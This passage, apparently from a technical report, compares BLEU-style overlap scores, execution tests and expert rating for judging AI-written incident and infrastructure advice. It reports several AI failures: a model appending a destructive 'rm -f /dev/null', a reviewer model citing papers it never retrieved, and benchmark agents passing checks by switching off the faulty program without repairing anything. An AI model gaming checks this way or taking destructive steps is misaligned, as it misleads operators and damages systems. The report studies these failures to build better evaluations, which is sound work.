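Individual errors matter less when the scores are used to choose between models, because many cancel out over a large test. *RECOM*, the study of answers to Reddit questions, tested this on 11,528 questions. It scored each answer against every direct reply people had posted and kept the best match. It then repeated the scoring with the answers shuffled, so that each question was paired with an answer to a different question.

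| | Five models | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU for single words | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| Usual BLEU | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |

All the models beat the shuffled answers on every score. But a shuffled answer, which belongs to a different question, still got about three quarters of the single-word BLEU score of a real one. The models were also hard to tell apart, because no two differed by as much as 0.14 standard deviations on single-word BLEU and their ranking depended on which score was used. Falcon3 ranked first on single-word BLEU, and Qwen2.5 ranked first on the usual version of BLEU.

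The models may have been about equally good. They were all of similar size, three model judges also had trouble separating them, and nobody rated the answers by hand. The comparison with shuffled answers is more informative because it shows that overlap scores can distinguish an answer about the right subject from one about something else. In an incident, though, the dangerous answers are usually about the right subject, so "rollback database deployment" and "rollback auth-service deployment" would both pass easily.

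A study of scientific peer review makes a better test because the systems differ more. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, had five AI systems write reviews of papers and rebuttals, which are authors' replies to reviews. People compared each system's texts with ones written by real reviewers and authors. GPT-5.2's reviews won 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's won 25 per cent. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and win rate across the systems, calculated from the published results. The last row is for a language model trained to judge whether one text is relevant to another.

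| Score | Reviews | Rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE for single words | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| BLEU for single words | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Usual BLEU | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Relevance model | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Su and colleagues' results are more favourable to overlap scores than their dismissive comments suggest. For rebuttals, counting single words ranked all five systems in exactly the order that people did. The usual version of BLEU did much worse and ranked GPT-5.2's reviews last, although people liked them best. With only five systems, swapping two of them in a ranking changes its correlation with the human ranking a good deal. The win rates are also all multiples of 0.05, so each may come from as few as 20 comparisons.

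Human preference can also differ from correctness. The researchers checked whether the systems had retrieved the papers they cited. GPT-5.2 often had not, yet readers preferred its reviews to all the others.

### The best case for overlap scores

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the strongest defence of overlap scores in *BLEUBERI*. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same request and choose the better one. They had other language models write reference answers, then checked how often users had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

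| Way of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model | just over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. BLEU, an overlap score that researchers have criticized for twenty years, did surprisingly well against two good reward models. Its agreement with human judgement was within a few points of theirs, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Combining BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone.

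In the warranty study, BLEU also put about 73 per cent of pairs in the right order, so it chose correctly about three times in four in two very different fields. That is better than chance, but at that rate BLEU would choose the worse of two incident plans about one time in four. An answer that chatbot users prefer also isn't necessarily safe to carry out.

The quality of the references mattered more than their number. With the very small model's reference, BLEU did worse than simply choosing the longer answer. Going from one good reference to five added about two points. Extra references mainly prevent correct answers from being marked as failures. If someone added `kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service` to the references for the login failure, that command's BLEU score would go from 0 to 1. The answer that begins "do not rollback" would keep its 0.79, because adding a reference doesn't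 remove any of the phrases it already matches.

Overlap scores are also reasonable for short factual answers. When Llama was given examples of short answers, ROUGE-L marked 28.1 per cent of its answers to the Google questions as correct, and the model judge marked 29.2 per cent. The totals were close, though the two methods could still disagree on individual answers.

Overlap scores also suit regression checks, which test whether a change to a system has altered answers that used to be correct. If an answer matches one an engineer has approved word for word, and the circumstances are the same, nobody needs to read it again. A sudden drop in the average score shows that something has changed. But any answer that isn't a perfect match still needs to be read, since replacing v2.3.0 with v2.4.0 changes only one token.

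### Training on overlap

Chang and colleagues then trained models with a method called GRPO, using BLEU as the score. The model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Most of the 5,000 training requests were for pieces of writing. The table gives each model's average score on four tests of following instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
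|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random scores | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training on BLEU worked far better than training on random scores, so the improvement wasn't just a side effect of more training. BLEU did slightly worse than the reward model for the two Qwen models and slightly better for Llama. Human raters found the answers from BLEU training about as good as those from reward-model training. These results suggest that training on BLEU taught the models more than how to copy stock phrases.

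The researchers chose writing tasks because BLEU agrees well with other measures on them. It did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in quite different ways. Commands and configurations are more like mathematics in this respect, and one wrong character can matter just as much.

The four answers to the login failure in the earlier example show what could go wrong. Suppose a model wrote all four during training. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation:

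| Answer | BLEU | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Do not roll back | 0.79 | +1.18 |
| Roll back to the faulty version | 0.60 | +0.53 |
| Roll back the database | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| The kubectl command that works | 0 | −1.52 |

Training would make the advice not to roll back more likely and the working command less likely. If the model also wrote an answer very close to the reference, that answer's probability would rise the most, which is probably why the method works when good answers resemble one another. The method is much riskier when several commands are correct but the reference contains only one.

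According to Chang and colleagues, earlier attempts to train on scores like BLEU resulted in unstable training and worse output. The cloud incidents suggest one way that could happen. CodeBERT was not trained on BLEU, but if it had been, its two stock mitigations would have received a higher reward than many real attempts to name the fix.

When Su and colleagues trained their own reviewing system, they rewarded similarity to a human review, measured by a language model instead of BLEU. They also checked that every cited paper appeared in the system's search log. Before training, the system had the best BLEU score of the five systems but very often cited papers it hadn't retrieved. It averaged −0.82 on a measure that gives −1 to any review with such a citation. After training, the average rose to +0.86 and readers liked the reviews slightly more, but the BLEU score fell by about a third.

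## Testing commands and configurations by running them

Execution testing grades a command or configuration file by what it does to a test system, so a correct answer can pass even if its wording differs from the reference. The command `kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service` scored zero against Drammeh's reference, although it would have ended the login failure. Running it on a copy of the system would have shown this.

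### How an execution test works

A test for the login failure would have four steps.

1. Build the test system. The tester starts a small cluster with the login service and its database, deploys v2.3.0 and then v2.4.0, sends simulated logins and confirms that about 45 per cent of them fail.
2. Apply the answer exactly as the model wrote it.
3. Check the result. Logins should succeed again and keep succeeding.
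4. Check for damage. The database should still have its records, the backups should still exist, and other services should still respond.

The fourth step is easy to skip. An answer whose commands performed the right rollback and then deleted the backups would pass the third step, because logins don't depend on backups.

One of two common ways to check the state of the system is to write a list of conditions. *CloudEval-YAML* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for 337 problems about configuration files for Kubernetes and two related programs. Each problem has a script that sets up the environment, applies the model's file, tests the conditions and cleans up. A list like this detects only the kinds of damage its author thought of.

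The other way is to run the reference command too. InterCode, a 2023 benchmark, runs the model's command and the reference command in identical containers (isolated environments on one machine), then compares the changed files and the printed output. This comparison can reveal unexpected damage, but it also rejects correct commands whose results differ harmlessly from the reference's.

### Shell commands

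*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of text similarity with execution. Bash is the usual command language on Linux. The researchers collected 300 tasks with two working commands for each, which gave them 300 pairs that a good scorer should accept. They then shifted one column by ten rows, so that each command was paired with one for a different task, to create 300 pairs that a good scorer should reject.

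The counts below are approximate, since they come from the published precision and recall.

| Scorer | Right answers rejected, of 300 | Wrong answers accepted, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, pass mark 0.75 | 183 | 1 |
| Embeddings of the commands | 36 | 50 |
| GPT-4 reads the commands | 147 | 0 |
| Run both, compare the words in the output | 105 | 2 |
| Run both, GPT-4 reads the commands and output | 27 | 3 |

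BLEU rejected 61 per cent of the commands that worked. Running the commands and comparing their output word by word was more accurate, but it still rejected about a third of the working commands. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report how much disk space a folder uses, but in different units. GPT-4 could recognize many such outputs as equivalent when shown them.

BLEU's single false pass is much less informative, because the wrong commands were for entirely different tasks, which makes them easier to reject than near misses. One of the paper's examples, `find /workspace -type f -amin +60`, lists files that nobody has opened for over an hour. Changing "+60" to "-60" lists the files opened within the past hour. With the commands split at spaces, the changed version gets a BLEU score of 0.76, just above the study's pass mark.

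During testing, the researchers also found a harmful answer that, unlike the invented answers to the login failure, came from a model. They had asked Llama 3.1, a small model, to remove empty folders. It wrote the reference command almost exactly, then added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that programs use to discard output. Running the answer corrupted the container. The answer has all six reference tokens, so its recall is 1.00, and its F1 is 0.71. Its BLEU score is 0.46, which would have been low enough to reject it.

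Execution tests also give wrong results. Westenfelder and colleagues checked InterCode's 224 tasks by hand and found that 102 had a faulty instruction, command or environment, and another 11 were duplicates. A model could fail one of the faulty tasks because a file was missing from the container. Models also fail when they put an explanation around a correct command. When the researchers extracted the command automatically and slightly changed the prompt, one small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 26 to 58 per cent.

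### Configuration files

Xu and colleagues used both BLEU and their own test scripts to score configuration files written by twelve models. The table shows six of the models, all long out of date. The last column is the share of files with the same settings and values as the reference, in any order.

| Model | BLEU | Passed the test | Same content as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 51.5% | 19.8% |
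| GPT-3.5 | 0.612 | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.537 | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.355 | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.289 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| WizardCoder, 34B | 0.238 | 5.6% | 1.3% |

BLEU ranked the twelve models well. Its Spearman correlation with the pass rate was 0.93, as good as any result for an overlap score in operations. But it greatly understated the differences between models. The larger Llama 2 model had more than half of GPT-4's BLEU score but passed only a sixth as many tests. BLEU also ranked the smaller Llama 2 model above WizardCoder, which passed twice as many tests.

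The last column also implies that at least three in five of GPT-4's working files differed in content from the reference, since 51.5 per cent of its files passed and only 19.8 per cent had the same content as the reference.

Xu and colleagues tried to predict the test results from the text scores instead of running the tests. They trained a classifier on eleven models' files and applied it to the twelfth's. The classifier usually got the ranking right, but most of its estimates were off by 5 to 30 per cent, and the worst by about 80 per cent.

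Cost need not rule out running the tests. For the full set of 1,011 questions, which includes reworded and translated versions, the cloud fees were between $0.71 and $5.51. The tests took over ten hours on one machine or half an hour on 64, while the text scores took 22 seconds to compute. Building the dataset was the greater expense because it took people more than 1,200 hours.

*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cheaper method for Terraform, a tool that creates servers, networks and databases from written configurations. For each of its 458 tasks, the benchmark first runs `terraform plan`, which works out what Terraform would create and catches basic errors, and then checks the plan against rules that an expert wrote for the task. It never creates anything, so it is closer to a dry run than to a full execution test.

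GPT-4 passed only 19.4 per cent of the time. The average BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs differed by just 8.3 per cent, and the researchers conclude that BLEU can't distinguish them. That conclusion may be too harsh. If the 8.3 per cent means percentage points, GPT-4's correct programs would average about 25 and its incorrect ones about 17, which is a real difference. Whether BLEU could separate individual correct programs from incorrect ones depends on how much the scores vary, which the paper doesn't report.

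GPT-4, the model judge in this study, approved 61.8 per cent of its own programs, and at least two thirds of those approvals were wrong. The `terraform plan` check alone was also too lenient. Kon and colleagues' wording is imprecise, but about half of the programs that passed it seem to have failed the second check, because they were valid but didn't do what the user had asked.

Newer benchmarks run more detailed checks. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) updates IaC-Eval and records separately whether a program fails at validation, planning or the policy check. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) merges a model's edits into an existing codebase and tests the resources, their permissions and the connections between them. This addresses the problem of one-line fixes in long files, since a model that returned the file unchanged would presumably fail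 the tests.

None of these studies reports how many answers with high similarity scores failed when run. They provide good evidence that answers unlike the reference often work, but their evidence that similar answers can fail comes from averages and single examples.

### Repairs on a live test system

Incident repairs are harder to test than configuration files because the system is already failing. *SREGym* has 90 incident-repair problems. In each, it plants a fault in a running application with simulated users and lets an AI agent investigate and make changes. It then checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, including the users' success rate and the state of the cluster. Agents running on models from early 2026 repaired between 40.4 and 78.5 per cent of the faults.

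The agents also submitted a written diagnosis, but it did not reliably predict whether the repair would work. After a correct diagnosis, between 68 and 89 per cent of repairs worked, depending on the agent and the conditions. After a wrong one, between 22 and 62 per cent still worked. Some agents recognized the symptom and applied a standard fix, while others kept trying. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Failed attempts do little harm in a test, but on a production system each could make the outage worse.

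SREGym would catch damage that stopped the application from working, but the paper describes no separate penalty for side effects. An agent could delete the backups and still pass if users' requests succeeded and the cluster looked healthy. The paper also criticizes two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, because agents can end the symptoms by finding and switching off the program that causes the fault, without repairing anything. *SRE-Marathon* comes closest to the fourth step of the test because it counts forbidden and out-of-bounds actions.

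### Recovery time without a running system

A measure can sound like the result of running commands when nobody has run anything. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. They report that their system recovers from cyberattacks up to 22 per cent faster than much larger models.

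In the main comparison, the models read logs from recorded attacks and wrote response plans, which the researchers compared with correct plans. Each action counted as one unit of recovery time, or two if it included unnecessary steps. The new system averaged 13.46 units, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.28 for OpenAI's o3. A shorter recovery time therefore means that a plan had fewer actions, or fewer actions with unnecessary steps. The researchers separately reported plans that failed to recover the system.

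The units have little to do with minutes. An example plan elsewhere in the paper has four actions that take 1, 120, 25 and 5 minutes, 151 in total, but it would take four units under the scoring rule. One of the correct plans includes disconnecting an infected server and replacing Windows XP on every server, and each counts as one unit.

Hammar and colleagues chose equal units because real durations vary between organizations, which is reasonable for comparing how efficiently models plan. But they don't explain in their evaluation section how they decided whether an action matched the correct one, and style may have had an effect. In a separate test, training raised the share of actions that matched from 16 to 89 per cent, but the F1 score for choosing the right type of action rose only from 0.93 to 0.97. They say the main benefit was that the model learned the style of the training answers.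 They also tried their system in two attack simulators, where it did about as well as a method trained separately for each attack.

### The right command on the wrong server

A January 2017 outage at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, shows how much can depend on where someone runs a command. GitLab had a primary database server, db1, and a secondary, db2, which kept a copy. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), db2 had fallen too far behind, and engineers had to copy the whole database to it again. The copying tool needed an empty data directory, so an engineer correctly wiped the one on db2. The tool then appeared to hang.

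About half an hour later, an engineer tried to clear the directory again but ran the command on the primary. According to GitLab's first account, quoted in InfoQ (2017), the engineer noticed the mistake within a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained. GitLab was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost roughly six hours of changes, which affected around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

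No AI was involved. A person chose the command and ran it.

GitLab's postmortem doesn't quote the command, but the engineer apparently ran the intended command on the wrong server. If so, the intended and actual commands were identical, and every overlap score would be perfect, including exact match. The texts differ only if they include the server's name. The table compares three instructions with "remove the PostgreSQL data directory on db2.cluster.gitlab.com", a reconstruction of what the engineer intended.

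| Instruction | Result | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | Clears the secondary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same words, with "db1" for "db2" | Destroys the live database | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| "empty the replica's database folder" | Clears the secondary | 0.17 | 0 |

An execution test could miss this error too. If the tester ran the command on a single spare database, the directory would end up empty, as intended, and the command would pass. To catch the error, the test would need two servers, an answer that specifies which one to use, and a final check that the primary still has its data.

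### What a passing test can miss

Test systems are usually smaller and less busy than real ones. A rollback that works on an idle cluster may overload the remaining copies of a service at peak traffic, and a test with only the login service can't reveal harm to other services that depend on it. Testers can add some of these conditions if they know which ones matter. For example, one SREGym problem sends 3,000 requests a second to a hotel-booking application, and a brief shortage of processing power then sets off a surge of repeated requests that continues after the shortage ends.

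Testers can easily overlook irreversible damage because they reset the system after each run. When the Llama command corrupted its container, the benchmark created a new one. GitLab could not replace its lost data this way. Its regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the mail system had rejected the warnings. The company restored the database from a copy an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose. Without it, the newest copy would have been almost 24 hours old. Testers could check for this risk by trying to restore lost data from the system's own backups before the reset.

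Some harm appears long after a test would have ended. GitLab's database ran for almost a year with its connection limit set to 8,000, which was far too high. During the incident, it would not restart until engineers lowered the limit to 2,000. Security faults can also stay hidden. IaC-Eval checks that certain access policies aren't empty, but not what they allow, so a program that gives everyone access could pass. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a security scanner on programs that models had written for IaC-Eval's tasks.

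Much incident advice can't be run as written. "Investigate recent changes" isn't a command, and "roll back gradually and watch the error rate" doesn't specify the batch size or the acceptable error rate. Someone has to turn such advice into commands before testing it, and may correct or introduce mistakes in doing so. Even configuration files can be too incomplete to test. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of files that automate software builds, measures whether each file is valid but doesn't treat validity as a measure of quality, because its prompt specifies minimal configurations and many correct answers are only fragments. When an answer can't be run as written, a person or a model judge has to assess the text, for example with a rubric.

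## Rating by human experts

Expert raters can find errors that word counts miss. An engineer who knows the login service should immediately reject "rollback database deployment to v2.3.0", even if the answer contains every word of the reference. Experts can also rate advice that can't be tested by running it. But they sometimes approve wrong answers, particularly when they see too little of the situation or are asked how similar an answer is to the reference instead of whether it recommends the right action.

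### What to ask the raters

In the warranty study, Mo and colleagues gave their raters a scale with six levels.

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Perfect match | Covers all the recorded actions, with none missing or incorrect |
| 0.8 | Strong match | Covers most of them, with only minor omissions or rewording |
| 0.6 | Partial match | Covers some key actions but misses important parts |
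| 0.4 | Weak match | Only a few actions or fragments are relevant |
| 0.2 | Minimal match | Largely irrelevant or incorrect |
| 0.0 | No match | Unrelated or invalid |

Human rating is a big improvement on counting words, because a person can recognize "replace tire" as the same repair as a 17-word record. But the scale measures how well an answer covers the recorded repair, so a rater who follows it will repeat any mistake in the record. Some of the warranty records contained administrative comments or an adjuster's notes instead of the repair. Raters gave 81.5 per cent of the trained model's answers a score of at least 0.8. The share rose to 92.0 per cent when the researchers kept only claims with clear, consistent records, and three other set-ups gained between six and eight percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from dropping difficult claims, but bad references probably made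 the models look worse than they were.

A bad reference can also let a wrong answer pass. In the few sidewall claims where the mechanic repaired the tyre instead of replacing it, the scale gives full marks to an answer that recommends the same unsafe repair. The raters had instructions to consider whether the answer was relevant to the claim, so a careful rater might have objected, but none of the scale's six levels is about safety.

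The alternative is to ask whether someone should carry out the action in this situation. The table compares the two questions.

| Answer and situation | Does it cover the reference? | Should someone do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The rollback reference, word for word, after the new version caused the errors | Fully | Yes |
| The same answer, when the database itself has failed | Fully | No |
| The same answer, at peak traffic with no spare capacity | Fully | Only gradually |
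| The same answer plus "then delete database backups" | Fully, with an extra action | No |
| "Repair tire" for a damaged sidewall, where the record is also a repair | Fully | No |
| "Replace tire" for the same claim | Poorly | Yes |

No level of the warranty scale fits the answer that deletes the backups. The answer includes an incorrect action, so it isn't a perfect match, but the middle levels are for answers that leave something out.

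### Designing the study

The raters should be engineers who have dealt with similar services and had no part in building the AI system. In Microsoft's studies of cloud incidents, the raters were the people who had resolved them. These people know the incident best, but they also know which fix worked and may mark down others that would have worked too. A second engineer who doesn't know the outcome is a useful check.

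Raters need to see what an engineer would have known when making the decision, including recent deployments, error rates, traffic and the services that depend on the faulty one. They should give their first verdict before they see the reference answer. If raters see traffic data that the model was not given, they may reject an answer that was reasonable without it. Rejecting the action is still right, since the service would fail whatever information the model had, but the remedy may be to give the model more information.

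Some evidence suggests that context changes safety ratings. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected three AI models' advice on health and money, and had a language model rate its safety from 1 to 7, with and without a profile of the person asking. For the most vulnerable people, the rating of the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For the least vulnerable, the rating stayed about the same or rose slightly. Because a language model did the rating, this is only indirect evidence about human experts.

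Blinding means hiding which system wrote each answer. Raters also shouldn't see the overlap score, and the answers should be in random order with the same formatting. Blinding won't always work. In Drammeh's study, one system wrote vague suggestions and the other wrote specific commands, so raters who had seen a few of each could probably have guessed which was which.

Correctness, safety and usefulness need separate questions:

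- Would this action fix the problem or help to find its cause?
- Could it cause harm in this situation, and how serious would the harm be?
- Is it specific enough for an engineer to act on?

An overall grade could make an answer that is safe but too vague to be useful, such as "investigate recent changes", look similar to one that is specific but disastrous, such as "delete the database". Separate ratings can show these differences. Specialists who rated policy recommendations, for example, found far more of them relevant than actionable.

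For harm, yes or no isn't enough. A severity scale for incident advice could look like this:

| Severity | Effect | Example for the login failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service" |
| 1 | Wastes time | "check the payment service's logs" |
| 2 | Prolongs the outage | "reinstall v2.4.0" |
| 3 | Makes the outage worse | "kubectl delete deployment auth-service" |
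| 4 | Causes permanent loss | "delete the database and its backups" |

Raters should record the severity of the worst step, because three good steps don't make up for a fourth that destroys the data.

Raters should also work independently before they discuss anything. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting research on medical mistakes, gives an example in which two nurses read each patient's record separately, then met to agree on what had happened. A physician made the final decision on whether the patient had been harmed and how severely. Keeping the separate verdicts lets researchers measure how often the raters disagreed.

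### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

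*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each rate ten items 0 or 1. Suppose the observers are engineers, the items are AI answers, and a 1 means unsafe.

| Number of answers | Owen says safe | Owen says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meg says safe | 5 | 3 |
| Meg says unsafe | 1 | 1 |

Meg and Owen disagree on four answers out of ten, so Dₒ is 0.40. Of their 20 verdicts, 6 are "unsafe" and 14 are "safe". Two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 would differ with a probability of 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095. They agree on 60 per cent of the answers, but that is barely better than chance.

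The correction matters most when harmful answers are rare. If two engineers each reject two answers out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 per cent of the answers but never agree that one is dangerous, and alpha is −0.02. For the same reason, the 94.2 per cent agreement between security engineers in *SIR-Bench* is hard to interpret without knowing how their verdicts were divided.

On a severity scale, alpha can also weight disagreements by size, for example by squaring the difference between the two ratings, so that 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 3 against 4. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

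Doctors often fall short of reliable agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked AI answers as correct or not. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1 per cent of the time on average, but alpha was only 0.598. Alpha was 0.208 for their ratings of how difficult the questions were.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions. The reliability of their average rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.940 for the Western diagnosis but 0.748 for instructions on how to take the medicine. An average of five is more reliable than one person's rating, and a standard formula converts between them:

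reliability of one rater = R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R)

Here R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters. One expert's rating would have a reliability of about 0.76 for the diagnosis and 0.37 for the instructions. If the same holds for incident advice, a single engineer may be enough to judge a root cause but not a mitigation.

### Why experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians marked whether AI health answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven unusual raters made almost no difference.

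Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. This supports giving raters a full account of the incident, but doing so won't remove most disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

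### High agreement without validity

Alpha measures whether raters agree, and they can all agree on a wrong verdict. Two copies of Drammeh's scoring program would have an alpha of 1 on the login answers, even though both would give full marks for rolling back the database. Engineers who compare answers with the same flawed reference could also agree perfectly and be wrong.

Discussion can raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, pairs of reviewers decided whether treatment had harmed patients. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they re-rated cases. Kappa would rise whether the reviewers had corrected mistakes or some had given way to a more confident colleague.

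A better check is to include some answers known to be wrong. Researchers could take a sound answer, change v2.3.0 to v2.4.0 or swap two services, and mix it in with the real ones. The share of these planted errors that raters reject shows how well they detect that kind of mistake. Answers that can be run can also be checked on a test system.

### Errors that experts miss

Experts can miss many planted errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. According to a summary by Epocrates, physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. The physicians were answering messages, as they would at work. Raters asked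 directly about safety may be more careful, but an engineer approving AI advice during an outage is probably in a position closer to that of the physicians.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were four points off but only 29 per cent of those two points off. Teaching videos are very different from IT operations, but experts may also miss a wrong version number, because it is a small change in an otherwise sensible text.

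Individual experts also differ a great deal. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012) had 30 physicians decide whether hospital patients had suffered harm from their care. Nobody knew the true answers, so the researchers estimated the physicians' accuracy from a statistical model of their votes. They estimated that the physicians detected 65 per cent of real harms on average, with individual rates ranging from 6 to 93 per cent, and wrongly reported harm in about 18 per cent of cases without harm.

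Using several raters helps if one objection is enough to send an answer for discussion. If raters make mistakes independently, then at the average rates from that study, two would catch 88 per cent of harmful answers and three would catch 96 per cent. But two would also object to 33 per cent of safe answers, and three to 45 per cent. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a fluent, specific answer may mislead all of them.

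### How many answers to rate

Suppose that experts rate n answers and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes the chance 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, experts would have to rate about 3,000 answers and find none harmful.

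*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule but warns readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. If raters notice only a share s of harmful answers, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). The table uses the 65 per cent average from the hospital study.

| Answers rated, none judged harmful | Upper limit if raters notice everything | Upper limit if they notice 65% |
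|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

Drammeh planned to have engineers rate 50 trials. Even if they had found no harmful answers and missed none, the true rate could have been as high as 6 per cent. For a team with 100 incidents a month, that would mean six harmful recommendations a month. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/n if the raters find one harmful answer and 6.3/n if they find two, where n is the number of trials rated.

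The rule also assumes that the rated answers are a random sample of those the result is supposed to cover. Rating 3,000 answers about the same login failure would put a tight limit on the rate of harmful advice for that failure, but not for a full disk or an expired certificate.

### Sending high-scoring answers to experts

Researchers often review answers with low scores, and Mo and colleagues reviewed only those. This is a good way to find out why answers fail, but it can't show how many bad answers pass, because false passes are among the answers that score well.

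Suppose a system has written 10,000 answers, 2,000 of which pass an overlap score, and 40 of those 2,000 are harmful. If experts rate 300 answers drawn at random from all 10,000, they will see an average of 1.2 harmful answers that passed, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will see none. If they rate 300 drawn only from the answers that passed, they will see an average of six for the same amount of work, and the chance of seeing none falls to about 0.2 per cent.

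Experts can find more errors by focusing on answers that two automatic methods disagree about. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examines a system that splits AI answers about heart disease into single claims and checks each against European guidelines. A physician reviewed 100 claims the system had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five that were wrong. Of the disputed claims, 27.3 per cent were wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent of those chosen at random. These percentages are consistent with three errors in 11 disputed claims and two in 89 random ones, which are too few to give a precise ratio.

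The researchers estimated that 3.2 per cent of all accepted claims were wrong, not 5 per cent, because the sample had more than its fair share of disputed claims. Anyone who samples this way has to weight each group by its true size:

overall error rate = sum of (group's share of all answers × error rate in the group)

The random group is still necessary, since it apparently contained two of the five errors. Two automatic methods can make the same mistake, and reviewing only their disagreements would miss it. A smaller sample of low-scoring answers is also worth including, to measure false fails. Masimov and colleagues checked all 606 claims that the system initially rejected, and only about half were real errors.

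For incident advice, it would also make sense for experts to read every high-scoring answer that deletes data, changes permissions or restarts a shared service, because one mistake there can do more harm than many others.

### The objection that experts are slow and inconsistent

Expert rating is slow. According to a review of AI systems that write medical notes, clinicians take an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft. At that speed, two engineers each rating the same 300 answers would need 45 hours in total, and 3,000 answers would take 450. Reading graphs and deployment records could easily take longer. Kempermann and colleagues used a model judge partly because qualified raters are hard to find and need extensive training.

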